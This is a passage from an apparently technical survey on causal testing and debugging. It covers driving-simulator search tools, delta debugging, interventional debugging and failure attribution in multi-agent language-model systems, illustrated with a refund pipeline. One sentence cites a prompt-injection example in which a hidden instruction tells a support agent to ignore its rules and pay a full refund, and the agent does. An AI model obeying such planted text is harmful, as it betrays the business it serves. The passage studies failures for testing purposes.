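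Each scenario took about nine minutes, so a session had time for only about a dozen. At six scenarios per round, CART typically completed two rounds and updated its model once between them. The results therefore depend heavily on the tests in the starting database. The researchers tried two, one with 39 tests that SAMOTA's developers had used and one with 100 random tests.

| Technique | Starting tests | Requirements violated (median) | Violations per session (average) |
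|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 100 | 50% | 13.65 |
| CART | 39 | 33% | 10.95 |
| SAMOTA | 100 | 33% | 8.80 |
| SAMOTA | 39 | 33% | 9.45 |
| SAMOTA | 0 | 33% | 9.10 |
| Random search | 0 | 33% | 5.25 |

Starting from 100 tests, CART violated significantly more requirements than every other technique except SAMOTA started from the same 100 tests, where the p-value was 0.055. The comparison with SAMOTA is the fairest, because running 100 scenarios takes about 15 hours and random search got no extra time to compensate. Starting from 39 tests, CART did not differ significantly from any other technique, including random search. No technique triggered a pedestrian violation. Increasing the starting tests from 100 to 150 did not improve CART's results, and it violated an average of 48% of the requirements with both.

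With 100 starting tests, CART found significantly more violations than every version of SAMOTA. With 39, it beat random search but not SAMOTA. Almost all of the 13.65 violations concerned two requirements, reaching the destination in time (7.5) and avoiding other vehicles (6.1). These were the easiest to violate, and random search violated each of them in at least 18 of its 20 sessions. CART's tests in these sessions were also significantly more alike than SAMOTA's. Many similar tests may help an engineer debug one kind of collision, but they are less useful for finding new triggers.

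### What the causal model contributes

To check the model's predictions, Giamattei and colleagues trained it on 50 random scenarios and had it predict the fitness of 50 others, repeating this 20 times. The average error was about 5%, against 15% for SAMOTA's surrogate. (The printed formula divides by the sum of the squared predictions where the description implies their mean, which would make both errors look about seven times smaller.) However, a search needs the right ranking more than the right numbers. The researchers compared each predicted ranking with the true one using rank-biased overlap, which equals 1 for identical rankings:

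$$\text{RBO} = q^{50} + \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_{d=1}^{50} A_d\,q^d.$$

A<sub>d</sub> is the share of the top d tests that the two rankings have in common, and q was 0.98. SAMOTA scored about 0.68 and CART 0.64. The researchers take such scores to mean that the rankings share 60 to 70% of their positions, but two random orderings share d/50 of their top d tests on average, which gives an RBO of 0.64. By this measure, CART's model ranked unseen scenarios no better than chance, and SAMOTA's did only slightly better. The low prediction error is compatible with this, because if most scenarios have similar fitness, a model that always predicts the average will have a small error but no ability to rank.

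CART may have found more violations, despite its model's poor ranking of tests, because training on 100 tests produced a better model than training on 50. The search rule may also explain much of the result. CART starts from the best known tests and changes one input at a time, and a test that already violates two requirements will often still violate them after one change. That would explain the similar tests and the repeated violations. SAMOTA uses a different search rule, so comparing the two programs cannot separate the effect of the causal model from that of the search rule. Measuring what the model adds would require running CART's search with an ordinary regression in place of the causal model, and again with random changes. The comparison in the 2023 paper by Giamattei and colleagues has the same limitation. An early version of their method found more collisions than a search with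 surrogate models, but that search also used a different rule, a genetic algorithm.

There is also a reason to expect little difference. The searches in both papers started from 100 random tests, and when inputs are assigned at random, an ordinary regression already estimates the effect of setting an input. This weakens the papers' argument for causal models, which is that ordinary prediction learns only correlations. One graph that Giamattei and colleagues learned has an arrow from road type to target speed. They interpret this as confounding, with road type affecting both the speed and the distance from the lane's centre. That happens on real roads, but in the simulator road type and target speed are both test inputs, and the road cannot influence a speed that the tester chose independently. The arrow may reflect chance, a rule about which scenarios are possible, or the search itself.

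A causal model could still help when only a few inputs affect an output. With 16 yes-or-no inputs, a regression that includes every pair of inputs has 137 coefficients, more than the number of starting tests. If the graph shows that only four inputs affect the output, 11 coefficients are enough. But ordinary methods, such as a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, can also reduce the number of coefficients.

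The causal graph has a clearer advantage when the system logs what its components pass to one another. Suppose the reader garbles the date on 40% of scans. The tester inserts garbled dates into requests that have text files and conflicting dates, and finds that the planner pays the wrong refund 72% of the time, compared with 5% when the dates are intact. If scans affect the refund only by garbling the date, the failure rate for scans with conflicting dates should be 0.4 × 72% + 0.6 × 5%, or about 32%. The tester can predict this without running such a request. An ordinary surrogate fitted only to the inputs and final refunds would have no data on that combination. CART's experiment did not test this, because its graph linked scenario inputs directly to the car's outputs, with no variables in between for perception or planning.

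The causal graph is also useful for learning from logs of ordinary traffic, where confounding does occur. A surrogate trained on the refund pipeline's logs would exaggerate the effect of scans if it left out the account type, and might miss that effect altogether if it included the garbled date. The tester can use the graph to decide which variables to include. Giamattei and colleagues say CART can start from recorded driving data, but all their starting databases consisted of test scenarios.

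### How adaptive search distorts the data

Even if the starting tests are random, the data stop being random once the search begins. Suppose the tester starts with 200 scanned requests, 50 for each combination of dates (conflicting or not) and signature block (present or absent). As before, 32% of scans with conflicting dates fail, compared with 2% of the others, and the signature block has no effect. The best request in the first round happens to have both conflicting dates and a signature block, so the search produces 200 variants that keep both features but differ in others, such as the product.

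| Requests with a scan | Number | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, conflicting dates | 250 | 80 |
| Signature, no conflict | 50 | 1 |
| No signature, conflicting dates | 50 | 16 |
| No signature, no conflict | 50 | 1 |

Overall, 27% of requests with a signature block fail, compared with 17% of those without one. The signature block is harmless, but it looks like a trigger because the search tested it mostly in requests that also contained a real trigger.

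A model that predicts failure from both features would not make this mistake, since the signature makes no difference among requests with the same kind of dates. More generally, the search chooses each input from earlier results, and the new run then produces its outcome as Y = f(X, U), where U is fresh noise. If U is independent of all earlier runs, then

$$P(Y{=}y \mid X{=}x) = P(f(x,U){=}y) = P(Y{=}y \mid do(X{=}x)),$$

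provided that X contains every input the search controls. Ordinary prediction from the full list of inputs therefore still estimates the effect of setting them, though it will be unreliable for combinations the search rarely tried.

A causal graph learned from data can give worse results. A discovery algorithm would correctly find that signatures and conflicting dates are correlated. If it draws the arrow from signature to dates, the model will predict that adding a signature makes the dates conflict. The simulated failure rates will be 27% with a signature and 17% without one, the same misleading figures as before. The tester can prevent this by forbidding arrows between inputs that the search program sets itself. CART's method lets users forbid arrows, but Giamattei and colleagues did not use this option in their experiment because they wanted to keep it fully automatic.

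The noise may also change over time. If the provider of the planner's language model updates it halfway through the search, the varied early requests run on the old model, and the later ones, which mostly have conflicting dates, run on the new one. An increase in failures could then come from the update rather than from the conflicting dates. Making perhaps one in five requests random throughout the search would reveal such a change and also provide comparisons the search would otherwise neglect.

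Stopping rules also distort average failure rates. Suppose several requests each fail half the time, and the tester reruns only the requests that fail the first time, once each. On average, half the requests end up with a measured failure rate of 0%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 100%, and these rates average 37.5%. Dividing total failures by total runs gives the correct 50%, since every four requests lead to an average of six runs and three failures. This doesn't help a tester who ranks individual requests by their measured failure rates, and some requests will rank too high because they happened to fail.

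### Finding failures with different causes

A search can return fifty failing tests that all have the same trigger. In CART's sessions, for example, ten scenarios that led to a violation of the required distance from other vehicles had different roads and weather, but nine of them had a motorcycle or other two-wheeled vehicle nearby. Giamattei and colleagues therefore suggest that Pylot may be bad at detecting two-wheelers. One of the two safe scenarios they list for comparison also had a two-wheeler, so the suggestion needs a test, such as rerunning a failing scenario without the two-wheeler.

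Poskitt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System*, built this kind of check into the search. They worked with a small but real water purification plant with 36 sensors and 30 actuators, such as pumps and valves. Each test overrides some of the sensors and actuators to push the plant into an unsafe state, such as an overflowing tank. When a test succeeds, the program removes one override at a time and replays the rest. If the plant still reaches the unsafe state, the program discards the removed override as irrelevant. Otherwise, it keeps that override as a cause. It then excludes every test that contains the whole set of causes and searches again, so the next successful test must reach an unsafe state in a different way.

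Without the check, a one-minute search found between 7,713 and 56,834 tests for each of 16 unsafe states, counting tests as different if their manipulations differed at all. With it, Poskitt and colleagues found only 33 sets of causes, between one and six per state. Every test from the unchecked search contained at least one of these sets, except for 3% of the tests for one state. An older search program by some of the same researchers had found one per state, so the new program found 106% more. Seven of the 16 states still had only one known set. For low pressure in the filtration stage, the causes included changing one valve, switching off two pumps, and opening two valves while switching on a different pump. An alarm designed to detect the first might miss the others.

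This method needs no causal graph because every removal is an experiment, but it requires many replays. Finding the causes of a single test took up to an hour on the plant. The outcome can also depend on the starting state. Some causes had an effect only when a tank was already nearly full, so a replay from another water level could produce a different result.

Randomness would be a bigger obstacle in the refund pipeline. Suppose a request with a scan, conflicting dates and a signature block has failed, and the tester removes the signature and replays it once. The signature is irrelevant to the failure, but the replay has a 68% chance of succeeding anyway, and if it did, the program would record the signature as a cause. To use the method, the tester would have to replay each version many times and compare failure rates. Once only the scan and the conflicting dates remained as causes, banning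 requests with both would direct the search towards other triggers, such as an outdated policy passage.

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Causal-Fuzzer, which looks for varied failures by learning a graph for each scenario. The tool divides the area within 50 metres of the self-driving car into 32 zones and records, at each moment, which zones contain other vehicles, what the car is doing (accelerating, slowing, turning left or right, or holding steady), and whether a collision has occurred. It uses this record to learn a graph whose arrows run from the zones to the car's actions, and from both to collisions. One graph links a collision to vehicles at the front right and rear right and to the car's own acceleration.

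The graphs guide the search in two ways. Causal feedback keeps a scenario for further use if its arrows form a combination that earlier scenarios lacked. Causal mutation changes the routes and speeds of other vehicles, favouring those in zones with strong outgoing arrows. For example, if a vehicle in the adjacent lane has an estimated effect of 0.73 and one approaching in the opposite lane has an effect of 0.04, the search mostly changes the vehicle in the adjacent lane. Half of the mutations are random.

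The researchers ran Causal-Fuzzer on Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in four kinds of traffic situation. In the version of the paper published in 2026, it found 96.5 violations on average, compared with 66.9 for the best competing method, and 13.6 distinct patterns of scene, action and violation, compared with 8.6. The gap in violations was wider in the 2025 version, at 98.4 against 42.4, but each method had only two ten-hour runs per situation, which is too few to judge how much the results vary. The number of patterns, unlike the number of violations, also favors Causal-Fuzzer because it counts the same combinations of arrows that the search tries to collect.

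Tang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. The average number of violations fell from 98.4 to 71.8 without the causal feedback, and to 52.6 with random mutations in place of causal ones. Both parts evidently help, but it isn't clear that they help because they are causal. Favouring the vehicle nearest to the car might work as well as favouring the one with the largest estimated effect, but the researchers did not test this. The learning algorithm also assumes linear effects and continuous noise, while the recorded variables are all yes-or-no. It is safer to treat the arrows only as a way of telling scenarios apart until someone removes a vehicle and shows that the collision no longer happens.

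### Language-model pipelines

Very little published work uses a causal model to search for failing inputs in language-model pipelines. Lyu et al. and Shah deliberately change systems of language-model agents, but mainly to explain how those systems behaved in recorded runs. The methods above would need several adaptations to work on these pipelines.

CART can try every value of an input because all 16 inputs have short lists of values. A customer's message has no such list, so the tester has to describe messages by features, such as whether the dates conflict, and the search can find only triggers that these features capture. A language model could write messages with the features the search specifies, but it would introduce the unwanted changes discussed earlier.

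The search also needs a graded outcome. Passing two metres from a pedestrian is closer to a collision than passing ten metres away, so the search can use the distance to choose what to test next. The traffic-rules requirement in CART's experiment had a yes-or-no outcome, and the eight configurations together violated it in only 3 of 160 sessions. A graded outcome doesn't guarantee that the search will find failures, since none of the configurations violated the pedestrian requirement, which had one. For refunds, the tester could use the difference between the amount paid and the correct amount, the failure rate over repeated runs, or the planner's probability of choosing "pay" when the correct decision is to refuse.

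Predicting which tests will fail saves less time when tests are quick. CART spent about seven seconds choosing each test, a little over 1% of the time it took to run one. If the refund pipeline answers in ten seconds, choosing a request would take almost as long as running it once. The search could still save time if each request needs 50 runs, but random search would be much more competitive than it was in the driving simulator. A fair comparison would give both methods the same total time, including the starting tests, and would add a version of CART's search that uses an ordinary regression.

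## Finding the smallest combination of conditions that suffices

Failing requests found by a search usually have many features besides those that cause the failure. Suppose the pipeline issued a wrong refund for a request with eight features that an ordinary, correctly handled request lacks: a business account, a signature block, a scanned invoice, several products, payment by card, conflicting dates, a plea for a quick reply and a weekend timestamp. Including or omitting each feature gives 256 combinations. For now, suppose that the pipeline is deterministic and that the refund is wrong exactly when the request has both a scanned invoice and conflicting dates. The tester wants to find this pair without trying every combination.

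### Delta debugging

Delta debugging removes groups of features from a failing case and keeps each removal that leaves the failure in place. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, use it to reduce a failing input automatically. It works as follows:

1. Split the features into two parts and test each part alone. If one fails, discard everything else and start again with that part.
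2. If no part fails alone, remove one part at a time and test what is left. If the failure remains, discard the removed part and continue with the others.
3. If no removal preserves the failure, split the features into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when each part is a single feature and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

On the eight features, the method needs 16 tests if it never repeats one. This count excludes the two results known at the start, that the request fails with all eight features and succeeds with none.

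| Test | Features in the request | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Correct |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Correct |
| 3 | 1, 2 | Correct |
| 4 | 3, 4 | Correct |
| 5 | 5, 6 | Correct |
| 6 | 7, 8 | Correct |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Wrong |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Correct |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Wrong |
| 10 to 13 | 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | Correct |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | Correct |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Wrong |
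| 16 | 3, 6 | Wrong |

The first six tests remove nothing because no part contains both the scan and the conflicting dates. Test 7 removes features 1 and 2, and test 9 removes features 7 and 8. The search ends after test 16 because the tester already knows that neither remaining feature causes a failure alone.

An earlier algorithm, from *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999), finds the same pair in 7 tests. It first tests the same two halves. The system succeeds with either half alone, so the failure must need at least one feature from each. The algorithm then searches each half while keeping all of the other half in place. It finds feature 3 in three tests with features 5 to 8 present, and feature 6 in two more with features 1 to 4 present.

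The number of tests depends on how the failure is distributed over the features. For n features, Zeller gives a best case of log<sub>2</sub>(n) tests for the 2002 method and a worst case of n² + 3n, or 3 and 88 tests for eight features. Real inputs often come closer to the best case. When the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 user actions, Zeller and Hildebrandt's program reduced these to 3 and cut the web page from 896 lines to the one that caused the crash. This took 139 runs in total, or 35 minutes on a computer of the time.

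### What "minimal" guarantees

Finding the smallest failing combination overall with certainty is impractical because it requires testing every subset. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller therefore aims for a weaker property called 1-minimality: the combination fails, and removing any single feature makes it succeed. Removing two features together might still leave a smaller combination that fails.

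For example, suppose the pipeline passes a request to a human whenever the message and the policy passage are in different languages, and the human always gets the refund right. A request has four features, in this order: a scan, a German message, conflicting dates and a German policy passage. The pipeline gets the refund wrong. Keeping only the first two or the last two features gives a correct refund, because only one text is then German and the human handles the request. Keeping any single feature also gives a correct refund. So does removing any single feature, because the request then lacks the scan, lacks the conflicting dates or goes to the human. Delta debugging therefore stops with all four features, although the scan and the conflicting dates would cause a wrong refund on their own if both texts were in English.

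This can't happen if the failure is monotone, meaning that adding features to a failing request never makes it succeed. In that case, no smaller part of a 1-minimal combination fails. The 7-test algorithm relies more on monotony because it tests each half with all the features of the other half present, and any of those could hide the failure. It also assumes the request contains only one failing combination. If an expired voucher also caused wrong refunds, either algorithm would find one of the two causes, and the tester would have to remove that cause and search again to find the other.

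Some combinations of features can't be tested. For example, a request can't have a scanned invoice if the tester has removed the invoice. In Zeller's work on program changes, applying only part of a change often produced a program that wouldn't compile, so he added a third test outcome, "unresolved", and suggested keeping related changes together. With these additions, his program took a few hours to search 178,000 changed lines and find the single change that had broken a debugger's connection to its graphical interface.

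The result also depends on which successful request the tester starts from. If the failing and successful requests both come from business accounts, delta debugging won't report the account type, even if the failure occurs only for business accounts. "Sufficient" therefore means sufficient when added to that successful request.

### Pairs of nearly identical tests

A developer who knows the smallest failing input may still not know what is wrong with it. In *Causal Testing*, Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2018) look for a successful input that differs as little as possible from the failing one. Their tool, Holmes, works inside a Java programming environment. It changes the input of a failing test in many ways, runs the variants, and shows the developer the successful ones most similar to the original.

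In one real bug, a software library failed to read the number 0Xfade but could read 0xfade, so the cause was the capital X. Delta debugging might have shortened the input to another failing string without showing that a lower-case x would have worked.

Several such pairs can also reveal an interaction. Johnson and colleagues imagine a map service that gives wrong directions from New York to Montreal. Routes from Toronto and Vancouver to the same address succeed, which counts against two causes a developer might suspect, the accents in the address and the length of the route. New York to Boston also succeeds, but Boston to Montreal and New York to Toronto fail. Only the failing routes cross the border, so neither address is at fault alone. Holmes would also show that only the failing run calls a function that converts distances to metric units.

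In an experiment, 37 developers identified the cause of a bug 86% of the time with Holmes and 80% with standard tools. This is weak evidence that Holmes helps. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference that small takes about 610 independent answers with each tool, or about 33 bugs per developer. The researchers also found that the method was applicable to 71% of a collection of real Java bugs and could help with 77% of those, or 55% of the total.

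Holmes measures similarity by both the number of characters that differ and the program statements that run. The second measure is of little use for the planner, since a language model runs much the same code whatever text it receives. A tester could instead compare the messages the components exchange in the two runs. The number of differing characters is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes, since changing "3rd" to "13th" takes three edits, far fewer than changing the greeting.

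### Switching off events in groups

Some failures come and go even when the input stays the same, so there is nothing in the input to remove. Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020), in *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, deal with such failures in programs whose parts run at the same time. Their method, AID, works with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about events in a run, such as "this function returned nothing" or "this task ran unusually slowly". It proceeds as follows:

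1. Run the program many times on the same input, and keep the predicates that were true in every failed run and in no successful one.
2. Draw an arrow from one predicate to another if the first came earlier in every run that contained both. This graph includes every possible causal arrow among these predicates, along with many false ones.
3. Where the graph splits into branches, switch off all the predicates in one branch together. If the program still fails, discard the branch.
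4. In the chain that remains, switch off the earlier half. If the failure stops, at least one cause is in that half, so divide it again. If the failure continues, discard the half.
5. After each round, also discard any predicate that was true without a failure or false during one. The exceptions are predicates that come before the ones switched off, because the intervention may have blocked their effects.

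Switching off a predicate means forcing it to take the value it has in successful runs, for example by delaying a task or making a function return the correct result. The developers must say which functions are safe to override. A program can safely receive a stored value for an average salary, but if it receives "salary updated" when no update took place, later steps may fail for a new reason. Likewise, the refund tool's reply should match what it did.

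Fariha and colleagues illustrate how AID reduces the number of rounds with an example of 11 predicates, three of which form the true causal chain leading to the failure. The first round switches off three predicates on one branch, and the program still fails, which rules out all three at once. In the sixth round, switching off the second predicate in the true chain stops the failure. Another predicate, P7, stays true even though the failure has stopped, so AID discards it without switching it off. The search takes 8 rounds, while testing the predicates one at a time would take 11.

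The researchers applied AID to three open-source applications and three Microsoft systems. They compared it with ordinary group testing, which also switches off several predicates at once but ignores the graph and draws conclusions only about the predicates it switched off.

| Application | Candidate predicates | In the true chain | Rounds with AID | Rounds with group testing (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
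| Npgsql (database connector) | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka (message queue) | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Cosmos DB (database) | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Data-centre network control | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Build and test platform | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Health monitoring | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

In Npgsql, one task increased a counter while another was reading it, so the reading task looked for an entry beyond the end of a list and crashed. In the Kafka application, the main task closed a connection that a slower task still needed. The Cosmos DB application stored entries for one second and failed when an occasional fault made its next task take longer than that. The three Microsoft systems failed because of a random number collision, two events in the wrong order, and two tasks competing for the same data. Their developers had been unable to find the exact causes for months, and they confirmed AID's explanations.

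AID took 89 rounds in total, and group testing could have taken up to 176. This comparison is unfair because it sets AID's actual count against group testing's worst case. When both methods were run on hundreds of artificially generated programs, AID was faster on average, and its slowest search took 52 rounds, compared with 217 for group testing. Part of the gain comes from the graph alone. In Kafka, 30 of the 72 predicates had no path to the failure, so AID could discard them before the first intervention.

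The gain depends on assuming that each failure has a single root cause and a single chain of effects. A scan and conflicting dates break this assumption because each also occurs in successful runs, so AID would discard both in its first step. Fariha and colleagues suggest adding compound predicates such as "A and B", but then the tester must include the right pair among the candidates. Pairing 72 predicates would add 2,556 candidates.

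### Test sets fixed in advance

In delta debugging and AID, each test depends on the previous result. When tests are slow but many can run at once, it may be better to choose them all in advance. A locating array is a fixed set of tests in which each possible trigger of up to a given number of conditions produces a different pattern of failures. The tester runs the whole set and identifies the trigger from the pattern.

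For three yes-or-no conditions, six tests are enough to find any trigger that consists of one or two conditions. The tests cover every combination except those with none or all of the conditions. The last three columns show which tests would fail for three possible triggers.

| Test | Scan | Conflicting dates | Signature | Trigger: scan | Trigger: scan and conflicting dates | Trigger: conflicting dates, no signature |
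|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Fails | | |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | | | Fails |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | | | |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Fails | | |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | | | |

There are 18 possible triggers, counting the absence of a feature as a condition, and each produces a different pattern. Five tests would not be enough, because if the tester left out any three of the eight combinations, at least one pair of conditions would appear in no test, or two pairs would appear in exactly the same tests.

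The reduction in tests is small here, but it grows with the number of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 800 possible triggers of one or two conditions and more than a million complete combinations. Telling 800 triggers apart takes at least 10 tests, because nine pass-or-fail tests can produce only 512 different patterns of results. Arrays used in practice need more than 10 tests, but far fewer than a million.

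The method requires an upper limit on the size of each trigger and on the number of triggers. The six tests above rely on there being only one trigger. They would also miss a failure that required all three conditions, because no test contains all three.

### Searching for joint causes among agents' messages

Lyu and colleagues look for the smallest combinations in a multi-agent system, but in the opposite direction from delta debugging. Their tool, CAM, starts with programming problems that MetaGPT has solved and inserts errors until the final code fails. It varies the 12 features mentioned earlier, which belong to four groups:

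- Specification: the problem statement, the natural language of the documents and the programming language.
- Analysis: the requirement analysis, the comparison with similar problems, the pool of requirements and the breakdown of the program's logic.
- Design: the data structures and the implementation approach.
- Dependency: the required packages, the list of files and the information shared between modules.

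A language model writes the errors, and the researchers judged 99 of 100 sampled errors coherent and realistic. This check makes it less likely that MetaGPT fails because a document is nonsense, but it doesn't show how often MetaGPT's own agents make such errors.

CAM first corrupts each feature alone, then tries pairs, and continues up to groups of five. There are 1,585 such combinations, but CAM allows at most 100 runs per problem, so it saves runs in three ways. If a combination has already caused a failure, CAM skips every larger one that contains it, since the larger one wouldn't be minimal. It moves on to the next size after 10 attempts in a row that don't cause a failure. When a combination doesn't cause a failure, CAM also records which other features' texts differ substantially from the originals, and skips all combinations of the same size made up of those features.

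The reason for the last rule is that the first corruption has already disturbed the changed features, so corrupting a few of them directly can't do more harm. But a changed feature isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose a tester corrupts the delivery date and the order number in the reader's output. The planner notices that they don't match the order record, rewrites its notes, looks up another policy passage and pays the correct refund. Under CAM's rule, the tester would skip corrupting the notes and the passage, because both changed and the refund was right. But they changed because the planner was correcting the error, and corrupting both might well cause a wrong refund. Lyu and colleagues introduce the record of changed features because agents can correct earlier errors, but that ability also makes the rule unsafe.

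To rank the features, CAM adds up their appearances in the minimal failing combinations and gives smaller combinations more weight:

$$FR(f) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\sum_{S \in S_p,\; f \in S} \frac{1}{|S|^2}.$$

P is the set of problems, and S<sub>p</sub> is the set of minimal combinations found for problem p. A feature scores 1 for a problem if it causes a failure alone, and 1/4 for each minimal pair it belongs to. The researchers ranked the features in 12 settings, using four sets of programming problems and three language models. The problem statement and the data structures were among the top five every time.

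The rankings agree well with human judgment. Two programmers examined 15% of the problems in each setting without seeing CAM's results and ranked the features by their effect on failures. The Kendall correlation between their rankings and CAM's, which equals 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.76 and 0.91. With 12 features and no ties, the two rankings put between 58 and 63 of the 66 pairs of features in the same order. Single features account for 81.6% of the total score, and CAM tests all of them, so the doubtful rule can have only a limited effect on the rankings. The programmers ranked individual features, so their agreement doesn't confirm the combinations.

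The first section reported that the programming language mattered only jointly with other features in 78.8% of cases. Each case is a minimal combination that includes the programming language, not a problem or a run. The language is the only feature in 21.2% of these combinations and appears with one other feature in 45.6%. Counting combinations can exaggerate how common interactions are, because a problem in which the language causes failure alone contributes only one combination, while another problem can contribute many. Suppose a wrong programming language is enough to cause failure in ten problems, and in ten others it causes failure only together with any one of four other features. The first group contributes 10 combinations and the second 40, so the language acts jointly in 80% of combinations but only half the problems.

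Lyu and colleagues also used the rankings to repair failures. They took 18 failed problems from each of the 12 settings and improved three features by hand, clarifying the text and adding explanations. When they improved the three top-ranked features, 73.6% of the problems succeeded, compared with 27.8% for three random features, 36.6% for the three earliest and 39.4% for the three longest. They did not rerun unchanged problems as a control, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the result, since the problems where they improved random features had the same chance of succeeding by luck. The manual editing is a more serious concern, because the top-ranked features include the problem statement and the data structures, and a person who clarifies those may be doing much of the programming.

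### When outcomes are random

So far, each combination has either always failed or always succeeded. But in the original refund pipeline, the failure rate is 32% with a scan and conflicting dates, 12% with a text file and conflicting dates, and 2% without conflicting dates. The smallest combination that suffices therefore depends on the failure rate the tester considers unacceptable. If the limit is 10%, conflicting dates alone are enough, but if it is 20%, the request also needs a scan.

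For random outcomes, the tester can measure an interaction as a difference between two effects:

$$I = (p_{11} - p_{01}) - (p_{10} - p_{00}),$$

where the first subscript of each failure rate p shows whether the request has a scan and the second whether its dates conflict. Here I = (32 − 12) − (2 − 2) = 20 percentage points. If the two effects simply added up, I would be zero. The answer can differ for ratios. If the rates were 2% with neither condition, 4% with the first, 6% with the second and 12% with both, I would be 4 points, yet the first condition would double the failure rate with or without the second.

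Methods that run each test only once are unreliable in this pipeline. Delta debugging follows the 16 tests in the table only if the four tests with both features all fail, which has a probability of 0.32<sup>4</sup>, or about 1%. The other 12 must also all succeed, which reduces the probability to about 0.5%. As with the one-at-a-time removals in the previous section, chance successes can make irrelevant features look necessary. In the worst case, delta debugging returns all eight features as necessary.

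A locating array has the same weakness. In the example with six tests, only the fourth contains both a scan and conflicting dates, and it succeeds 68% of the time. If the fourth fails and the second also happens to fail, the pattern points to the wrong pair, conflicting dates without a signature block.

Fariha and colleagues repeat each intervention several times and discard the predicates they switched off if the program fails even once. This works if removing the cause stops the failure completely. In the refund pipeline, however, 2% of requests fail even without conflicting dates. If the tester removes the conflicting dates and makes 12 runs, there is a 22% chance that at least one fails, which would lead the tester to discard a real cause. With 50 runs the chance rises to 64%, so more repetition makes this mistake more likely. The tester should instead compare failure rates with and without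 the conflicting dates.

Lyu and colleagues set the temperature to zero instead of repeating each intervention. This doesn't make every hosted model repeatable, as explained in the section on learned components. Even when it does, a harmless rewording can lead the model to write different code. If harmless edits turned 5% of solved problems into failures, and CAM tried all 66 pairs of features on one solved problem, an average of 3.3 pairs would cause a failure by chance, and CAM would record them as joint causes. The researchers repeated the analysis three times and found that the rankings were stable. But averages over many problems can be stable while many individual combinations are wrong, so this supports the rankings more than the claims about interactions.

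Repeating each test solves the problem but requires many more runs. Suppose the tester runs each of the 16 delta-debugging tests 100 times and counts a test as failed if at least 21 runs end in a wrong refund. The whole search then follows the table about 95% of the time, but it takes 1,600 runs. The 7-test algorithm would need 700, as long as no feature hides the failure. CAM already uses about 25 million tokens in each of its 12 settings, so doing each run ten times instead of once would take about 250 million per setting.

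Randomizing all eight features at once uses the runs more efficiently. The tester tosses a coin for each feature in each run, so every run provides information about every pair. With 800 runs, each of the four combinations of scan or no scan and conflicting or consistent dates occurs about 200 times. That gives roughly a 94% chance of detecting the 20-point interaction, even after allowing for the 28 pairs being tested. Larger combinations are harder to find this way. If a trigger needed five particular features together, only about one run in 32 would contain them all.

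## Locating the component, agent or step responsible

A tester who knows that a scan and conflicting dates trigger wrong refunds still has to decide which component to repair. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the component, agent or step responsible for a failure in a particular run.

The component that produces the bad output is often not the cause. A refund tool may pay the wrong amount because the planner passed it that amount. A car's control module may steer into an obstacle because the perception module never reported it. Shah gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The failure comes from the decision to pay, one step before the call that moves the money.

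### Correcting one component at a time

A direct test is to replace a component's output with a correct one and see whether the failure stops. Nushi, Kamar, Horvitz and colleagues did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017) with an image-captioning system. One component recognised what was in the picture, another composed sentences, and another ranked them. Crowd workers corrected a component's output, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and the researchers measured how much the final captions improved.

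The same test on the refund pipeline could use the requests that have a scan and conflicting dates. As before, 32% of these fail, but only 5% fail when the reader gets the date right. Suppose a person takes over the planner's decision and always asks the customer which date is right.

| Corrected component | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Reader | 5% |
| Planner | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

Correcting the reader lowers the failure rate by 27 points, and correcting the planner lowers it by 32. These drops add up to 59 points, although only 32% of the requests fail, because most of the failures need an error in both components and either correction prevents them. The drops therefore show what each repair would achieve alone, rather than each component's share of the blame. The tester can usually choose between the repairs by comparing these effects.

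Correcting a component can also make the system worse, as Nushi and colleagues warned. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days after delivery, past the current 30-day limit. The retriever returns last year's policy, which allows 60 days, but the reader misreads the delivery date as 70 days ago, so the planner correctly refuses. If only the date were corrected, the planner would compare 40 days with the old 60-day limit and wrongly grant the refund.

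A person can easily supply the one correct transcript of an invoice, but an agent's next step usually has many acceptable versions, and a run may contain dozens of steps. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the responsible step.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the usual benchmark for such methods. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 come from systems generated by an algorithm and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from systems built by people and average 51.6 steps. A method must name the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest step where replacing the wrong action with a right one would have made the run succeed.

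The language models in the original study did only slightly better than chance at finding the right step. The best method found it in about 14% of runs. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) estimate that choosing a step at random would find it in 13.5% of the short runs and 5.2% of the long ones.

Although the definition of a decisive error describes an intervention, the benchmark's labels come from people who read the logs and discussed their disagreements. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the labels and considered 14 uncertain, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped:

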